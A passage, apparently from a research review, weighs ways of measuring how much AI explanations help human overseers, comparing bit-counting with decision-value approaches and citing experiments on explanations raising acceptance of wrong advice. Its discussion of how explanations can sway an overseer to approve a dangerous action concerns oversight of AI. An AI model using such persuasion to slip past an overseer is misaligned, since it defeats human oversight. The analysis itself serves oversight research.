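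Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies a sender that can distinguish more situations than the receiver. Nixon gives an advanced AI model and a human overseer as an example of such a pair. In one numerical example, a sender with 16 memory states separates past observations into 781 classes, and a receiver with one state separates them into 289. If all classes are equally common, the sender needs to transmit at least log₂(781/289) ≈ 1.4 bits per step. At lower rates, the receiver cannot always act as the sender intends, whatever code they use. The theorems cover agents with limited memory in environments with finitely many states, but the experiments use only eight small simulated environments. The paper treats applications to alignment as qualitative unless they follow directly from a theorem.

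### Finding a value for capacity

Cao assumes a capacity and leaves measuring it to future work. The laboratory figures for tones and key presses can't supply the value, because they come from other tasks and C depends on the targets. Xing analysed a closer case, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was nearer to a given angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about the difference between the bars. If each of an employer's answers carried as much information about the clean-up policy, with no overlap between answers, the agent would need at least 25 answers to choose the right policy 90% of the time. Participants varied sixfold in how strongly their choices depended on the difference, so even a careful measurement of one overseer's capacity might be a poor guide to another's.

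## Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Capacity limits how many bits a verdict can carry, but the same number of bits can be very useful to one overseer and useless to another. The main alternative to counting bits is to value an explanation by how much it reduces the loss from the overseer's decisions.

### Equal bits, unequal value

Suppose a filter on the file server picks out 100 doubtful requests, 50 of them dangerous, and the engineer gets a one-word summary of each. There are three ways to write the summaries:

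- The all-clear version marks 25 of the safe requests "safe" and everything else "doubtful".
- The alarm version marks 25 of the dangerous requests "dangerous" and everything else "doubtful".
- The best-guess version marks every request "safe" or "dangerous" and is wrong 18.4% of the time in either direction.

Each version carries 0.31 bits about the correct verdict. In the all-clear version, for example, two-thirds of the 75 "doubtful" requests are dangerous, so 0.75 × H(1/3) = 0.69 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain. The table shows the lowest average loss that a perfectly rational engineer could reach when the less serious kind of error always counts as a loss of 1.

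| Summary | Bits | A missed danger costs 10 | Both errors cost 1 | A false alarm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All-clear | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Alarm | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best guess | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

If approving a dangerous request is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the engineer should reject any request with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. Without a summary, that chance is 50%, so the engineer rejects everything. The alarm version changes it to 33% or 100%, and the engineer still rejects everything. The all-clear version lowers it to zero for 25 requests, so the engineer can approve them. A summary is useful here only if it moves the engineer's estimate across the 1 in 11 threshold.

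### Three measures of value

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, build a method of evaluation on this idea. To use it, a researcher has to specify the possible verdicts, the possible true states, the payoff for each pairing, and how likely each state is given what the reader sees. With losses in place of payoffs, let L*(S) be the lowest average loss that an ideal decision-maker could reach after seeing S:

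L*(S) = E[ min over verdicts a of E[loss(a, V) | S] ]

V is still the correct verdict and X the full record of the case. If A₀ is the verdict a person gives without the explanation, the three measures are:

- Theoretic value: L*(nothing) − L*(X)
- Human-complementary value: L*(A₀) − L*(X)
- Behavioural value: people's average loss without the explanation, minus their average loss with it

Suppose the full record always shows whether a request is dangerous, and a missed danger costs 10. The theoretic value is then 0.50 per request. If the unaided engineer rejects all 50 dangerous requests but also 30 safe ones, the average loss is 0.30, so the human-complementary value is 0.30. If reading the all-clear summaries reduces the number of safe requests the engineer rejects to 22, the behavioural value is 0.08.

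The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the value can show before any experiment that a task leaves little for an explanation to improve. They also prove, as a counterpart of the data-processing inequality for decisions, that an explanation computed from the record and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who has both. Such an explanation can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the record. The clearest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues may have helped people in this way.

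To compare particular explanations, the researcher can calculate how much each would add to the person's own verdicts. The all-clear summaries clear 25 safe requests, and the engineer already approves 20. If those 20 are all among the 25, the summaries can lower the loss by only 0.05. If none are, they can lower it by 0.25, though they still carry the same 0.31 bits.

The human-complementary value measures what an ideal analyst could infer from the person's verdicts, so an overseer who always gave the wrong verdict would appear to have nothing left to learn. Decision information has the same weakness.

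Behavioural value can be negative even when an explanation is accurate. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of AI advice as the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge minus a penalty for using it badly. One source of this penalty is correlation neglect, which means treating two signals as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose old file dates make the odds 4 to 1 that a deletion is safe. The engineer should reject it, since a 20% chance of danger is above the threshold of 1 in 11 (about 9%). The agent then explains that the deletion is safe because the files are old. If the engineer counts the dates twice, the odds become 16 to 1, the apparent danger falls to 6%, and the engineer approves.

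### When explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed that the AI system was much more accurate than the people in earlier experiments that seemed to show explanations improving decisions. Anything that led people to follow the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores, and they would have done better still by leaving the decision to it.

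The team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In experiments with 1,626 participants, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw its answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for its answer reached 88%. None of the explanations, including those written by an expert, made people significantly more accurate than the AI's answer and confidence alone did.

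On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out in overall accuracy. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by 2 percentage points and of wrong ones by 10. If the AI is right 84% of the time, accuracy on a yes-or-no question rises by only 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08 points. But if rejecting a right answer counts as a loss of 1 and accepting a wrong one as a loss of 10, the average loss rises by 0.14 per decision.

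On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Participants found most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less as a result. They could learn this because they found out after each review whether they had been right.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of reviews. Most of the explanations contained almost nothing that would have improved on people's own verdicts, and their measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. According to the paper, the method would have predicted this result before the experiment. That seems plausible, but they did the calculation after the result was known.

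They also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people find very hard. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a 95% interval of 3 to 10. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so much of the benefit may have come from people following the model more often. Behavioural value measures whether decisions improved, but telling whether the explanation's content improved them requires a placebo, such as random highlights.

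### A test on sparse autoencoder features

The third demonstration concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to decide whether a model had been trained on toxic text, given a prompt and the model's continuation. The explanation listed one to five of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder, each described in plain English.

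For an ideal reader, the value of the list levelled off at three features, which alone provided about 96% of the value available from all the evidence. The actual reader gained much less. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but improved by 2 percentage points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. Since the fourth and fifth features added almost nothing for an ideal reader, the actual reader probably used them to recover what it had missed in the first three. A designer who considered only the information in the list would have stopped at three features, which was too few for this reader.

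However, the language model Qwen3-14B simulated the human decisions, and it also wrote the descriptions. Its instructions told it to act as a security analyst only in the condition with features, so the wording may account for part of the small effect. The ideal reader had labelled examples from the two models it was judging, which an auditor would not have for a new model. Features that separate these two models also may not separate others.

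### Surprise and what the reader misses

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, keep bits as the unit but adjust them to the reader. They measure an explanation M by how much it reduces a user's surprise at the model's prediction Ŷ:

I(M; Ŷ | U)

U is the user's own summary of the case, such as a rough estimate from a few familiar facts. Suppose a monitor's danger score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed facts with variances of 4, 2 and 1, and an explanation may mention only one of them. An engineer who already knows the fact with variance 4 gains the most from the one with variance 2, which cuts the remaining variance from 3 to 1 and so provides ½ log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. A new colleague who knows none of the facts gains the most from the one with variance 4, which provides 0.61 bits but would tell the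 engineer nothing new.

Their algorithm collects the user's summaries for a set of cases, then finds the few features that best predict what those summaries leave unexplained. They used it to explain predictions of a point's brightness in an aerial photograph of Helsinki, with the average brightness nearby in place of a user's summary. They did not test it on people.

The main difference from Guo and colleagues' approach is that Jung and Nardelli measure information about the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. If the monitor wrongly scores a deletion as harmless, an explanation that makes the score unsurprising does well on their measure and may also persuade the engineer to approve the deletion. Their measure suits a user who wants to understand the monitor, but an overseer needs information about the correct verdict.

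An explanation can be tailored to the reader and still be judged by the decision. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI system's prediction. They disguised two of the six facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that only the AI could interpret them. Some participants saw how much each fact had moved the prediction. Others saw the same numbers, with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information people usually missed.

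People's average error fell by 6.9 percentage points between their first and second estimates when they saw the highlights, by 5.9 points when they saw the plain numbers, and by 6.0 when they saw no explanation. The numbers were therefore useful only once the highlights showed people where to look. Highlighting improved the result by about one point, in a task designed to have a gap in people's knowledge. It did not help with another AI system that, like the people, couldn't use the disguised facts.

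### Pooled results from experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effect size as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

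The same team then built a pipeline in which language models find papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the pipeline's results for generative AI, from an almost entirely different set of papers. The table gives both sets of results.

| Analysis | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
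| Vaccaro and colleagues, all | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| *AutoAnalysis*, all | 1,955 (171 in the last column) | 0.53 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and the team suggested that researchers emphasize them less. Some explanations may still be useful. The analysis compares experiments that differed in many other ways, and a helpful explanation in one could offset a misleading one in another.

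*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI help when it came with an explanation (p = 0.002). But the team calls this analysis exploratory, did not correct for multiple comparisons, and reports the gain only over people working alone. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that an explanation can increase this gain just by making people defer to a system that performs better than they do. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, also found that people did better with AI systems that explained their outputs, but that the explanations were not the main reason.

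Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, although its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so some other difference between them could be responsible. If feedback is the reason, overseers are at a disadvantage, because an engineer who rejects a deletion may never learn whether it was safe.

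In the 2024 analysis, whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered far more than explanations. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (effect size +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In an experiment with the same design on detecting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is discouraging for the oversight of systems that are more capable than their overseers. However, most of these experiments counted all errors equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare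 but very serious mistakes.

### When to count bits and when to count losses

The case for judging explanations by their value is strongest when there is one known decision. If the engineer can only approve or reject a deletion, and the company knows roughly how harmful each error would be, bits that can't change the decision only take time to read. Value also depends on which errors an explanation prevents. The full trace and the paired arguments prevented different errors in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

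Measuring an explanation in bits is more useful when nobody knows what the reader will have to decide. An incident log may later help an engineer restore files, a lawyer decide whether to notify customers and an accountant estimate the damage. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds up the rewards from each possible decision, weighted by how likely the reader is to face it, which works if the writer can list the decisions.

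If the writer can't list the decisions an explanation should improve, mutual information is a reasonable substitute measure of its value. Amin and colleagues make the reason precise. Suppose the reader states a probability instead of a verdict, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to what turns out to be true. The value of an explanation to an ideal reader then equals its mutual information with the truth. For each of the three summaries in the first example, the expected loss falls from 1 bit to 0.69, a gain of 0.31. This logarithmic loss is also a weighted sum of the losses from approve-or-reject decisions at every possible threshold. Mutual information therefore measures value across every way of weighing wrong approvals against wrong rejections, including many that a particular overseer will never use.

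Guo, Ustun and Hullman offer a stricter test for cases where the harm from each kind of error is unknown. It uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which one explanation is more informative than another if it is at least as good for every decision. A researcher can check this by comparing the two at each threshold, but often each is better at some thresholds. The all-clear summaries, for example, are better when missed dangers do great harm, and the alarm summaries are better when false alarms do. Both have 0.31 bits, so counting bits would not distinguish them.

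Bits also measure how much the engineer has to take in, which the theoretic value leaves out. By theoretic value alone, the engineer might as well read the whole log for every request, but all the requests in the queue share the same limited time. To divide that time sensibly, the engineer needs to estimate both how much each explanation would improve the decision and how many bits it would take to absorb. If 50 more bits would lower the expected loss by 0.10 on one request and 0.02 on another, they should go to the first.

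Rate-distortion theory can combine the two measures if the distortion function uses the real costs of each error, as in the earlier example where a missed danger cost 100. The most value that R bits can provide is then

D(0) − D(R)

where D(R) is the lowest average loss possible at that rate. When a missed danger costs 10, D(0) is 0.50 and D(0.31) is almost exactly 0.25. The all-clear summaries reach this limit, while the alarm and best-guess summaries use the same rate and save nothing. If the company has the costs backwards, though, it will choose the alarm summaries, which are worthless to the engineer.
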